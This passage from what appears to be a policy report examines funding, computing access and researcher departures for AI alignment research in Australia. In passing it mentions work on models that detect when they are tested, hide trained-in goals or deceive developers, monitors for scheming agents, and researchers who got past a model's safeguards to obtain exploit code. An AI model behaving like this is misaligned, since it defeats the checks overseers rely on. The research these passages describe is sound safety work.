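Explore is a more realistic prospect. The Australian Research Council (ARC) plans to launch it in early 2027 to fund riskier, more exploratory projects. It will make about 150 awards a round, each worth $50,000 to $400,000 a year for up to three years. During its consultations, the ARC heard that its assessment might be too conservative for highly novel research, and an alignment applicant would make the same complaint. However, Explore will get only about 5% of the money, and the ARC has not yet settled how it will choose assessors for the new schemes.

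The industry-linked schemes offer larger grants. In October 2026 the Australian Research Council (ARC) gave 17 research hubs and training centres an average of $4.9 million each, according to its *$82.5 million awarded for 17 new Research Hubs and Training Centres*. Industry partners put about $65 million in cash into ARC projects in 2024, roughly double the 2015 figure.

Alignment researchers would probably struggle to find such a partner. A manufacturer will pay for research that improves its products. An Australian bank might pay for useful safety work, such as testing whether its customer service chatbot is reliable, but it has little reason to fund a study of whether future models will deceive their developers. The companies that build frontier models have the most direct interest in that question, and they mostly build them overseas.

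### Money from outside Australia

The Alignment Project funds only alignment research, so its applicants, unlike the ARC's, don't have to convince anyone that the field matters. But they face more competitors. The first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The fund shortlisted 101 and made 60 awards, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded, a lower rate than for Discovery Projects.

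The fund's awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The £27 million total averaged £450,000 for each of the 60 winners, or about $900,000 at two dollars to the pound, and the fund could add computing credits. It was also open to nonprofits and companies, which cannot administer a Discovery Project.

The fund was also meant to be quick. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, shortlisted researchers had four weeks to finish a full application with a sponsor's help, and the institute aimed to decide three to five weeks later. By comparison, Discovery Projects applicants in the 2026 round waited 28 weeks between the closing date for full applications and the first results.

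The 60 projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. It is unconfirmed whether any went to an Australian university. The three that the institute described at length all went to North American teams. Australia's AI Safety Institute is one of the fund's backers, so the federal government is helping to pay for academic alignment research that may all happen elsewhere.

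Canada is a useful comparison because its government and its research organisation CIFAR backed the fund from the start. In one Canadian project, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will study failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch (CIFAR, 2026). If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing the problem. Statisticians already have tools for estimating the risk of rare events, and Jiang plans to apply them to language models. Many Australian statisticians could have made a similar proposal without belonging to an alignment group.

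When the UK AI Security Institute announced the awards, it said that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund is now unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Few philanthropic grants to Australian academics for alignment research are known, and most of those are small. The largest known grant went to Hutter from the Future of Life Institute. Vamplew's grant from Founders Pledge was less than a fifth of the average Discovery Project grant.

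Bigger philanthropic programmes exist overseas. Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy, supports projects such as "Long-Term Safety Behavior of Agents", according to its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. The AI Safety Fund has paid the nonprofit Apollo Research to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming, and its other grantees include the California Institute of Technology and Morgan State University, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Universities can therefore win this money, but a grant for one project, from a funder that may not offer another, gives them little reason to create a continuing post.

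### Whether anyone applied

The ARC could fairly reply that it funds excellent research in any field but can't fund proposals it doesn't receive. The published figures are consistent with this, since the computing panel's success rate is close to the average. The ARC also funded the projects on safe agents and language model vulnerabilities.

A year with no alignment grants would be weak evidence that assessors are unfair, because Australian academics probably submit few alignment proposals. If they submitted five a year and each had a 12% chance of success, there would be a 53% chance that none were funded, even if assessors were perfectly fair. With 20 proposals, that chance would fall to 8%, but Australia has so few alignment researchers that the actual number is probably closer to five than 20.

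The shortage of proposals might result from how the ARC awards grants. An academic who expects assessors to be puzzled by alignment may propose something on cybersecurity or crops instead, and the alignment idea will never appear in any statistics. The Federation and Deakin researchers describe spending their time on other funded projects, which fits this explanation. However, this is one group's account, from an appeal for money, and they do not say whether they had ever asked the ARC to fund their safety work. Vamplew's staff profile at Federation lists grants won but not failed applications.

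The Alignment Project's records could help settle this. If many Australians applied and did no better with assessors who knew the field, assessors' unfamiliarity with it is probably not the main problem. If hardly any applied, even to a fund created for alignment, the ARC's reply looks right.

The ARC has even better evidence, because it holds the scores for all 12,889 expressions of interest it received in the 2025, 2026 and 2027 rounds. It could search those expressions of interest for alignment proposals and compare their success rate with that of other machine learning proposals.

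## Access to computing power and frontier models

An average ARC grant that pays for a postdoctoral researcher and two students leaves about $42,000 a year for everything else. Whether that covers a group's compute depends on what the group studies, since alignment research ranges from theory that needs no computing power to work that requires a level of access to frontier models that no university can buy.

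### What different kinds of alignment research need

Theory and experiments on very small models need almost no compute. Vamplew and Foale's 2026 paper on agents that stop receiving rewards after training makes its main point with a two-move problem that a reader can work through by hand.

Experiments on open-weight models need GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI. To record or change a model's internal activity, a researcher has to load the whole model into GPU memory. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau did this at Mila in their 2026 study of whether models detect when they are being tested.

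Researchers who need only a model's answers can pay to query a closed model over the internet. The developer runs the model on its own hardware and charges by the amount of text. The 2026 study *EvalDetectBench* could use this method because it needed only the models' verdicts on its transcripts.

Other questions require a frontier company's cooperation. To find out when a model started to deceive its trainers, a researcher would need checkpoints, the copies that a developer saves during training. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped the company spend thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before the model launched in June 2026. They were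 testing for misuse, but testing an unreleased model for deception would require the same kind of access. Anthropic named no university among the testers.

### What three studies would cost

Suppose a group wants to repeat something like the Mila study on six models of up to 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the largest takes up 16 gigabytes, so each model fits on a single GPU. Fifty hours per model comes to 300 GPU-hours, or 600 if doubled to allow for mistakes. At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour for a recent GPU (about US$3.50), the computing would cost $3,000.

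The largest open-weight models are much more expensive to study than smaller ones. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision. Nvidia's H200, a GPU that several universities have bought recently, has 141 gigabytes, so the model needs 15 of them, or in practice 16, because H200s usually come in servers of eight.

The group might fine-tune (further train) five versions of this model, perhaps giving each a hidden goal for other researchers to find. To save memory, it could freeze the original parameters and train a small add-on. If each version takes 48 hours on 16 GPUs, the five use 3,840 GPU-hours. Analysing them for 200 hours on the same GPUs adds 3,200. Doubling the total to allow for mistakes gives 14,080 GPU-hours, which would cost about $70,000.

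Paying for queries is the cheapest option. A study in which 12 models each read 746 transcripts involves 8,952 readings. If a transcript averages 10,000 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word) and developers charge $10 per million tokens, running the whole study twice would cost about $1,800.

| | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of one year of an average ARC grant ($239,000) | Share of the $42,000 left after staff and students |
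|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to 12 models | none | $1,800 | 0.8% | 4% |
| Six small open-weight models | 600 | $3,000 | 1.3% | 7% |
| One trillion-parameter model | 14,080 | $70,400 | 29% | 168% |

The prices and running times are assumptions, and GPU rental prices can change a lot in a few months. At $10 an hour, the large study would cost $141,000, more than employing a postdoctoral researcher for a year. The small open-weight study would cost $6,000, which an ordinary grant could still cover.

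Retraining every parameter of the large model would be even harder. A common method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter because it tracks how each one is changing. That comes to 16,000 gigabytes, which requires at least 114 H200s working together.

### The national supercomputers

Australia has two national research supercomputers. The ANU hosts Gadi at the National Computational Infrastructure (NCI) in Canberra, and the Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre runs Setonix in Perth. Researchers can win time on both through a yearly competition, the National Computational Merit Allocation Scheme.

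Pawsey's *NCMAS* says the scheme's assessors consider the quality of the project, the investigators' records, whether the work suits the machine, and the likely benefit. A new alignment group would be weak on investigators' records for the same reasons as at the ARC. It might also lose marks for inexperience with supercomputers, since assessors look for experience that matches the size of the request.

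The scheme is also built for large jobs. The smallest request Pawsey accepts for ordinary work on Setonix is 1 million service units, and an hour on one GPU uses 128 of them. The minimum is therefore about 7,800 GPU-hours, 13 times what the small-model study needs. Pawsey warns that applications near the minimum are unlikely to beat projects that need a supercomputer's expensive internal network. The trillion-parameter study would need 1.8 million units, which clears the minimum and is only about 1% of the 160 million GPU units on offer for 2026. (It would really need more, because Setonix's GPUs are slower than H200s.)

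Competition for supercomputer time has become much tougher. The 2026 round drew 245 applications for more than 2.2 billion hours, nearly three times the supply, according to Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*. Garland writes in *While AI Data Centres Boom, Public Research Hits a Wall* that the success rate fell from the usual 70–80% to the mid-40s. An alignment lecturer who had won ARC funding, where the odds are about one in eight, could still easily fail to get computing time for the project.

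Those 2.2 billion hours cover ordinary processors as well as GPUs, so they are a poor measure of the GPU shortage. Demand may exceed supply by less for GPUs. In a separate scheme for Pawsey's partner institutions, researchers requested about 1.4 times the available GPU time, compared with 1.6 times for ordinary processors.

Researchers also have to apply for computing time on a yearly timetable. Applications for 2027 closed on 2 October 2026, and results are due on 18 December, according to the University of Wollongong's *Research computing and systems*. A researcher who wants to study a model released in November will have to find computing time elsewhere or wait for the next round.

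Many of the national GPUs are also old. ANU reports that Gadi has 776. UNSW's *GADI & Pawsey* gives an earlier count of 640, and Pawsey's guide for applicants lists the GPUs in Gadi's nodes as Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017. If those 640 are all V100s and still running, at most 136 of Gadi's GPUs are newer. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the trillion-parameter model would take at least 63 of them.

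Setonix has more than 700 GPUs, according to Pawsey's *Voices of Discovery*. Its main GPU nodes use a 2021 AMD design, but some AI software runs only on Nvidia hardware. Sweden's national computing service had the same problem with its AMD machine. It added 32 Nvidia chips and gave priority to researchers whose programs the AMD chips did not support, according to NAISS's *New Grace Hopper GPU resource available for Medium allocations* (2025). Pawsey also has some newer Nvidia chips, but in the 2026 round it offered them for simulating quantum computers.

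### University machines and credits

Universities and research organisations had 2,241 GPUs of their own in 2024 for over 6,000 researchers, or roughly one for every three, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). Several universities have since bought or announced newer machines.

The University of Sydney has 24 H200s, according to the Sydney Informatics Hub's *Introduction to the SIH GPU Cluster*. The trillion-parameter study would occupy 16 of them for 37 days, and other users at the university would probably object. The University of Queensland bought 24 of AMD's MI355X chips, with 6,912 gigabytes of memory in total, according to its *UQ supercomputer to deploy some of the world’s most powerful GPUs*. Eight of these chips could hold the study's model. The upgrade was due to open in July 2026 to any of the university's researchers with an account,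 according to the university's *Advanced Bunya upgrade about to go live* (2026).

Monash planned to spend $60 million on an AI supercomputer called MAVERIC, and La Trobe bought three H200 systems for medical research, according to Information Age's *Australian universities turn to AI supercomputers*. MAVERIC was due to start in early 2026 with one of Australia's first installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Monash's *About MAVERIC compute platform*. UNSW's shared cluster has 25 GPU nodes of mixed ages, some with H200s, according to UNSW's *About Katana*.

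Researchers can also run small studies on the national machines without entering the merit round. According to the *Sydney HPC Scheme*, the University of Sydney buys time on Gadi and Setonix and gives it to its researchers every quarter, up to a cap and without assessing merit. Wollongong takes requests for its own share every quarter. A lecturer at either university could probably run the 600-hour study without spending any of the grant. Someone at a smaller university might have to rent GPUs, but $3,000 is a small expense.

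Companies and funders such as the Alignment Project also give researchers credits to spend on computing or on querying models. Credits for querying a closed model are less flexible than credits for computing, because the researcher can't see the model's parameters or record what happens inside it.

### New money for research computing

The federal government has funded both national facilities. In 2025 it approved $55 million to renew NCI and $22 million to upgrade Setonix, according to the Australian Department of Education's *Funding for projects through the NCRIS 2025 Guidelines* (2025). It has since announced another $82 million for what Hill, in *Major funding boost strengthens Australia's national research infrastructure*, calls "AI-ready data and powerful next generation supercomputing".

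Less than half of the $82 million is specifically for AI computing. The figure matches three items in the Australian Department of Education's *NCRIS Funding Announcement*:

| Recipient | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NCI | A national compute capability for AI and machine learning | $32.2 million |
| Pawsey | Federated data infrastructure | $30.3 million |
| Australian Research Data Commons | AI-ready data | $19.6 million |

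Assuming each GPU and its share of a server costs $75,000, NCI could buy about 430 GPUs if it spent all of its $32.2 million on them. It will buy fewer, because the project needs staff and software, and NCI's director, Andrew Rohl, told ANU that the money would also help refresh NCI's core systems. Even 200 modern GPUs would more than double what Gadi probably has now.

Research bodies say Australia needs much more computing power. A submission to the government by the Sydney Informatics Hub (2025), a research computing unit at the University of Sydney, described national GPU capability as "catastrophically far behind". The Australian Academy of Science (2025) called for an urgent long-term strategy and investment. It has also rejected a notional $100 million for national high-performance computing as too little even to maintain what exists, according to InnovationAus' *Scientists push government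 for $2bn supercomputing plan*. These bodies would all benefit from more spending, so "catastrophically" may be a bit strong, but the competition for computing time shows that the shortage is real. The government is due to receive a new national plan for research infrastructure by the end of 2026, according to the Australian Department of Education's *2026 NRI Roadmap Progress Update* (2026).

### What the Anthropic agreement gives universities

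More GPUs would not give academics access to closed frontier models. The Australian government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, and two of its clauses concern researchers. Anthropic "will also explore opportunities" to work with Australian academic institutions, including on AI safety research, and "intends to take steps" towards giving local industry and researchers access to its infrastructure. The memorandum describes itself as a statement of intent with no legal effect (Australian Government, 2026), and it doesn't specify an amount of compute, a number of researchers or a date.

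Anthropic's commitments to Australia's AI Safety Institute are more definite. The company agreed to share findings with the institute about new models' capabilities and risks, and to take part in joint safety evaluations, according to Anthropic (2026). Academics might benefit if the institute involved them in that work, but the memorandum does not require it to.

Anthropic also announced $3 million in credits for querying its Claude models. The credits went to the ANU, Curtin University, the Garvan Institute of Medical Research and Murdoch Children's Research Institute. Anthropic did not publish each institution's share, but an even split would give each $750,000, slightly more than an average ARC grant. Most of the projects it described are medical. The ANU is using Claude to analyse genetic data on rare diseases and in new computing courses, and Curtin's data science institute will use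 it for research in fields ranging from health to law.

None of the announced projects is about alignment. They use Claude as a tool to study other subjects, whereas an alignment researcher would want to study Claude itself. An alignment group could do useful work with the same credits, because $750,000 would pay for *EvalDetectBench* about 400 times over at the prices assumed above. The agreement could therefore help universities do alignment research, but so far it has provided nothing specifically for alignment researchers.

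### The staged release of cyber models

Companies have also started to give some customers access to their most capable models before others. In 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It first gave access to the US government and a few mostly American companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. In the policy report *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, Merchant (2026) writes that Australian organisations got access only when the programme expanded, and argues that Australia should negotiate better terms. OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to users it had vetted.

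Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, along with Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was intended for general use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only a few Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 to use for defensive cybersecurity.

These restrictions matter most to security researchers. Someone studying whether a model flatters its users or hides its mistakes could usually use Fable 5 or an older model. The restrictions would hinder a study comparing the same model with and without strong safeguards, because it would need both versions.

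### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

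The government worried that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique over 99% of the time.

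On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the Commerce Department's letter, which removed the licence requirement, including for a "deemed export", the legal term for sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States.

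The directive probably did little direct damage to Australian research. It lasted less than three weeks, Fable 5 had been out for only three days, and American academics lost access too. But it showed that the US government can restrict a model by nationality with immediate effect. Moving to the United States would not have helped Australian researchers, because the directive also barred Australian citizens at American universities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check the nationality of their AI users. Restrictions by nationality would be especially awkward for a university lab with doctoral students from several countries.

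The new filter also flags more harmless coding requests than before, and when it blocks one, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Users get a notice, but a researcher who missed it could record some of Opus's answers as Fable's.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and a significant amount of compute for testing and research. Neither promise covers foreign universities.

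### Which research the constraint blocks

Limited compute and access block some alignment research in Australia. Without the developer's help, an academic cannot look inside a closed frontier model, trace how its behaviour developed over training or test it before release. Retraining all of a trillion-parameter model would take more GPUs than the Sydney, Queensland and La Trobe machines have combined. Australian universities cannot afford to build a frontier model from scratch. Merchant cites one estimate of US$500 billion for an attempt at frontier development.

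Australian researchers can still work on theory, run small experiments, pay to query models, and do most studies of small open-weight models. Chinese models trail the American frontier by months, according to Merchant, and many of the best have downloadable weights. These models are close enough to the frontier for research on many questions, such as how to detect a goal that somebody has deliberately trained into a model.

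Slightly older models may not be close enough to the newest ones if the problem being studied grows with capability, as the ability to spot tests seems to have done in *EvalDetectBench*. A researcher using older models might therefore find a detection method that works well on them and not discover that it fails on the newest ones. An Australian group could check some of this with paid queries, but it couldn't look inside the newest closed models to find out why the method failed.

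University researchers elsewhere, including the Mila team, work under many of the same limits. The University of Manchester's *Current System Configuration* lists 204 GPUs, 32 of them H200s, which is close to what Sydney has. Some American universities have many more GPUs. The Texas A&M University System's *Hardware Specifications* lists 760 H200s, with 720 available to researchers. Those 720 provide more GPU-hours in a day than the whole trillion-parameter study needs. But hardly any university, however many GPUs it owns, can study a closed model's training checkpoints without the developer's agreement.

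These few machines are too small a sample to show whether universities with more compute are more likely to have alignment groups, but the Australian evidence suggests that a lack of compute isn't the main reason there are so few. The ANU hosts Gadi and has Claude credits, but it has no dedicated alignment group. Hutter's theoretical work there needed very little compute, and he still left for DeepMind. The Federation and Deakin researchers asked donors for money almost entirely to pay a research assistant. Australia has many computer vision groups, which depend on GPUs too.

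Compute could still matter indirectly. A student who wants to work on the largest models may choose a company or a richer university over an Australian lab that can't run them. An academic may also avoid a topic because they expect reviewers to want results from newer models than their university can run. Neither decision would show up in the figures for GPU demand. But hardware for one large study a year would cost about $70,000, a little over half the cost of a postdoctoral researcher, and a university willing to create a continuing post in alignment could probably fund that too.

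## Why trained researchers leave

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, built a research group on how neural networks learn, despite the problems with grants and compute. For a few years it was probably as close as any Australian university came to having a dedicated alignment group. In early 2025 Murfet gave up his tenured post to direct research at a nonprofit, and several people from the group now work overseas or outside universities.

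### The Melbourne group and its theory

Murfet started out in pure mathematics, mostly algebraic geometry and logic. His website, The Rising Sea, lists a preprint from October 2020 called "Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good", followed by six master's theses completed between October 2021 and October 2022. Three are about neural networks, one is about the geometry of computer programs, and two are pure algebra.

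The preprint's title refers to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over about 20 years. Much of classical statistics assumes that changing a model's parameters changes its predictions, but in neural networks this often isn't true. For example, you can usually double the parameters on a neuron's inputs and halve those on its outputs without changing the network's behavior. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview on the alignment podcast AXRP, Murfet explains that networks that solve a problem in different ways differ in how much their parameters can change without affecting their predictions.

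The local learning coefficient measures how little of this freedom a trained network has. Some nearby parameter settings keep the rise in the network's error within a tiny tolerance. The coefficient depends on how quickly the region of such settings shrinks when the tolerance is halved.

If a model with two parameters, x and y, has error x² + y², the acceptable settings form a disc, and halving the tolerance halves the disc's area. If the error is (x + y)², raising x and lowering y by the same amount does no harm, so the acceptable settings form a long strip, and halving the tolerance shrinks its area by only 29%. The area is proportional to the tolerance raised to a power called the coefficient, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, because the data constrain less of the model.

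*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure and a practical way to estimate it. The method randomly nudges a network's parameters while pulling them back towards their trained values, and measures the average rise in error. Edmund Lau and Murfet were at Melbourne, and their co-author Susan Wei listed a Monash address.

The coefficient matters because the theory uses it to predict which solution an ideal statistical learner will prefer. Roughly, the learner picks the solution with the lowest value of

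nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error and λ is the coefficient. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a complicated one has an error of 0.45 and a coefficient of 30. After 1,000 examples the simple solution scores 569 and the complicated one 657, so the learner prefers the simple one. After 10,000 examples the scores are 5,092 and 4,776, and the preference has reversed. The switch happens at about 3,200 examples.

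Alignment researchers want to detect switches like this in real models, since a model might start solving problems in a new and dangerous way without its error changing much. Murfet told AXRP that his team had found four or five stages in the training of small language models, mostly hidden in the ordinary error curve. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), an agent trained to act in a simple grid world also learned in stages. Its performance improved in sudden steps, and the coefficient rose at each one.

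It is still uncertain how useful this will be for large models. The formula describes an ideal learner, and developers train real networks by a different process. Murfet said in the interview that nobody had rigorously justified the step from the ideal learner to real networks.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the connection on a billion-parameter language model, using 154 snapshots from its training to study how it learned to match brackets. When a component became more important to the task, the model's predictions also tended to become more sensitive to that component's parameters, with a median correlation of 0.51. But much of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model, which makes it less useful for finding the particular part that has changed. All three researchers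 work at the University of California, Los Angeles, so researchers outside Melbourne are at least using the Melbourne group's measure.

### From Melbourne to Timaeus

Timaeus launched in October 2023 with a grant of US$142,000 (about $200,000) to apply singular learning theory to alignment. Its three core staff had backgrounds in physics and mathematics, and none of them worked at Melbourne. They took their research agenda from Murfet, who kept his university post. Commenting on the launch, he wrote that he had plenty of experience running an academic group but found building an institution much harder, and that he was asking university colleagues for advice.

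The arrangement probably helped the university at first. Timaeus hired research assistants, planned a hackathon in Melbourne and wrote papers with the university's researchers. It also wanted to bring established scientists into alignment because it thought the field had too few senior researchers and mentors.

Timaeus then grew much faster than a university group could on ordinary grants. In a review of its work, Timaeus reported that by February 2025 it had grown from four staff to eight and had about US$2.5 million (about $3.6 million) for the year. A chief investigator with two average-sized Discovery Projects, the maximum allowed, would have had about $480,000 a year.

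Murfet left at about the same time. In *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile for MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, he writes that he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. He has not publicly explained his reasons in any detail. Timaeus's budget could easily have been one of them, since it let him direct a full-time team without teaching or winning a grant for each new researcher.

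In June 2026, Timaeus staff and members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded a larger nonprofit called Sequent, which has since become Resolution. The founders, who include Murfet, wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million. If those are US dollars, the lower figure is about A$143 million, or 38% of what the ARC gave to all 526 Discovery Projects in its October 2025 round. The main office is in Berkeley, but some researchers work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

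### What remained at the university

Some of the research has therefore stayed in Melbourne, and Murfet may not have left the country. But the university lost a supervisor with a continuing post, and Resolution is unlikely to replace that supervision because it plans to hire experienced people and not to recruit anyone who still needs substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for junior researchers. Students like those who wrote theses with Murfet in 2021 and 2022 would probably be too junior for a job there.

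A few people stayed at the university for a while. According to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025), Zhongtian Chen was still at Melbourne in April 2025, by which time Murfet was at Timaeus. Rohan Hitchcock, who wrote one of the 2022 master's theses, went on to a doctorate at Melbourne and CSIRO with public scholarships. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists Hitchcock's affiliations as Resolution, Melbourne and CSIRO.

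The Sydney programme for mathematicians in late 2025 still listed Murfet under Melbourne, but that affiliation may have been old or honorary. It is unclear whether another continuing academic took over the group. Wei would have been an obvious candidate, since Timaeus had listed her at Melbourne in 2023, but she seems to have moved to Monash, which at least keeps her expertise in an Australian university.

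### Where other researchers went

The ANU also trained people who became prominent in alignment. Jan Leike, who worked with Marcus Hutter on the dogmatic prior, finished a doctorate there in 2016. Leike later worked at DeepMind, helped lead alignment research at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Tom Everitt completed an ANU thesis on safe artificial general intelligence in 2018 and joined DeepMind. Australia had attracted both researchers from Europe but did not keep them.

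Ryan Kidd, who has a physics doctorate from the University of Queensland, became a leader of MATS, a programme in Berkeley. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and few people in Australia can offer that mentoring. Kidd was also one of the main backers of Timaeus's first grant.

| Researcher | Training or post in Australia | Later position | Date of later position |
|---|---|---|---|
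| Jan Leike | Doctorate, ANU, 2016 | DeepMind, OpenAI, then Anthropic | Anthropic from 2024 |
| Tom Everitt | Doctorate, ANU, 2018 | DeepMind | By 2019 |
| Marcus Hutter | Professor, ANU | DeepMind | 2019 |
| Ryan Kidd | Doctorate in physics, Queensland | MATS, Berkeley | By 2023 |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Master's, Melbourne, 2022 | Cambridge, then Oxford | Cambridge by 2023, Oxford by 2026 |
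| Edmund Lau | Research student, Melbourne | UK AI Security Institute | By late 2025 |
| Daniel Murfet | Tenured academic, Melbourne | Timaeus, then Resolution | Timaeus from early 2025 |
| Rohan Hitchcock | Master's, Melbourne, 2022, then doctorate | Resolution | By 2026 |
| Liam Carroll | Master's, Melbourne, 2021 | Gradient Institute, Australia | After October 2023 |

A list of known leavers cannot give a departure rate, because researchers who join famous laboratories are much easier to find than those who take jobs at Australian banks. Calculating the rate would require a record of everyone who finished a relevant degree in a given period.

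The closest thing to a complete cohort is the three students who wrote master's theses on neural networks under Murfet in 2021 and 2022. Farrugia-Roberts went to Britain, Carroll stayed in Australia, and Spencer Wong is hard to trace. One or two of the three therefore left, but even if Wong's career were known, three people would be too few to draw much of a conclusion about the country.

Carroll, by contrast, found safety work in Australia. After graduating, Carroll was an independent researcher on a philanthropic grant and also worked as a research assistant at the ARC's centre on automated decision-making and society, building a simulated music recommender with ChatGPT. Carroll now uses singular learning theory to develop safety tools at the Gradient Institute, a nonprofit, in a job partly funded by Timaeus, another nonprofit, according to the Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*.

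### Pay

In early 2025 Timaeus advertised research and engineering jobs at US$70,000 to US$140,000 a year (about $100,000 to $200,000), depending on experience and location. The jobs were remote, but Timaeus expected to open an office in Berkeley or London within six months and planned to sponsor visas.

| Position | Approximate pay per year |
|---|---|
| Doctoral student's stipend (assumed earlier for grant costs) | $35,000 |
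| Early-career researcher (ARC modelling, 2023) | $97,000 |
| Lecturer to full professor, typical university scales | $110,000–$220,000 |
| Timaeus researcher or engineer (2025) | $100,000–$200,000 |

The pay gap is largest for recent graduates. Timaeus asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience only for its research lead. Its research scientists and engineers needed a bachelor's degree and some research or engineering experience. A strong graduate could therefore earn almost three times a doctoral stipend, even at the bottom of the salary range, although stipends are usually tax-free, which narrows the gap somewhat. A senior academic, by contrast, may well have taken a pay cut to join, so pay probably explains little of Murfet's move.

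Frontier companies pay much more than nonprofits. Meta reportedly offered one researcher US$250 million over four years, according to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, Schneier on Security, 2026). Such offers are rare, but no university could match even a small fraction of that amount. The essay also cites evidence that companies can hire researchers for about 20% less if they let them publish, so some researchers will give up money for academic freedoms.

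### Colleagues, mentors and equipment

An alignment researcher in Australia has few people nearby who can check a proof or suggest a better experiment. Resolution's founders argue that science moves fastest when talented people work in the same building and talk regularly. They had an interest in saying so, because they were recruiting for an office in Berkeley, but a lone lecturer in Australia would probably agree.

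A late 2025 survey of 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy also suggests that professionals value contact with researchers elsewhere. The charity Good Ancestors asked them about jobs at Australia's AI Safety Institute. Strong international connections were the most popular attraction, at 67.9%, and 90% said that an overly bureaucratic culture would put them off, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). The survey concerned a government employer, so it is only indirect evidence about universities.

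Better equipment might also have drawn people to Timaeus. In 2025 it advertised for an engineer to scale experiments to models of around 100 billion parameters. Timaeus says that estimating the local learning coefficient takes more memory than training the model. Training commonly needs 16 bytes per parameter, so a model that size would take up at least 12 of the University of Sydney's 24 H200s. A doctoral student could do the mathematics in Melbourne but would struggle to run the largest experiments there.

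Finally, a graduate who wants to stay has almost no continuing alignment posts to apply for. Those who stay usually take a short contract on somebody else's grant, or work in another field and do alignment on the side.

### The survey of career barriers

Thirty-seven people in Australia and New Zealand answered an undated survey about what was holding them back in AI safety. Seventeen worked in the field and 20 wanted to. Twenty-one gave technical work as their current or ideal career, 13 gave governance and policy, and three gave movement building.

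The organiser interviewed 35 people for about an hour each and grouped what they said into 15 barriers. Survey respondents then rated each barrier from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), with 3 meaning "moderately".

| Barrier | Everyone | Technical | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of local, well-paid safety jobs | 3.11 | 2.81 | 3.46 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 3.30 | 2.62 |
| Confusion about how much training they need | 2.72 | 2.55 | 3.08 |
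| Lack of good local training programmes | 2.49 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| Lack of good feedback on their work | 2.08 | 2.50 | 1.23 |

The first two barriers are effectively tied. With 37 people, the difference between 3.11 and 3.03 is three points in total, so the two would have been equal if one person had rated local jobs "somewhat" instead of "extremely". The gap between the career groups is more informative, though the groups are small. Technical people rated mentorship as their biggest problem, and that problem gets worse when a senior academic leaves.

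None of the 15 barriers is a lack of compute. This fits the evidence that compute is not the main constraint, although perhaps few of the interviewees had reached the stage of running large experiments. Many respondents also felt isolated. Of the 36 who answered, 26 said they felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing a safety career.

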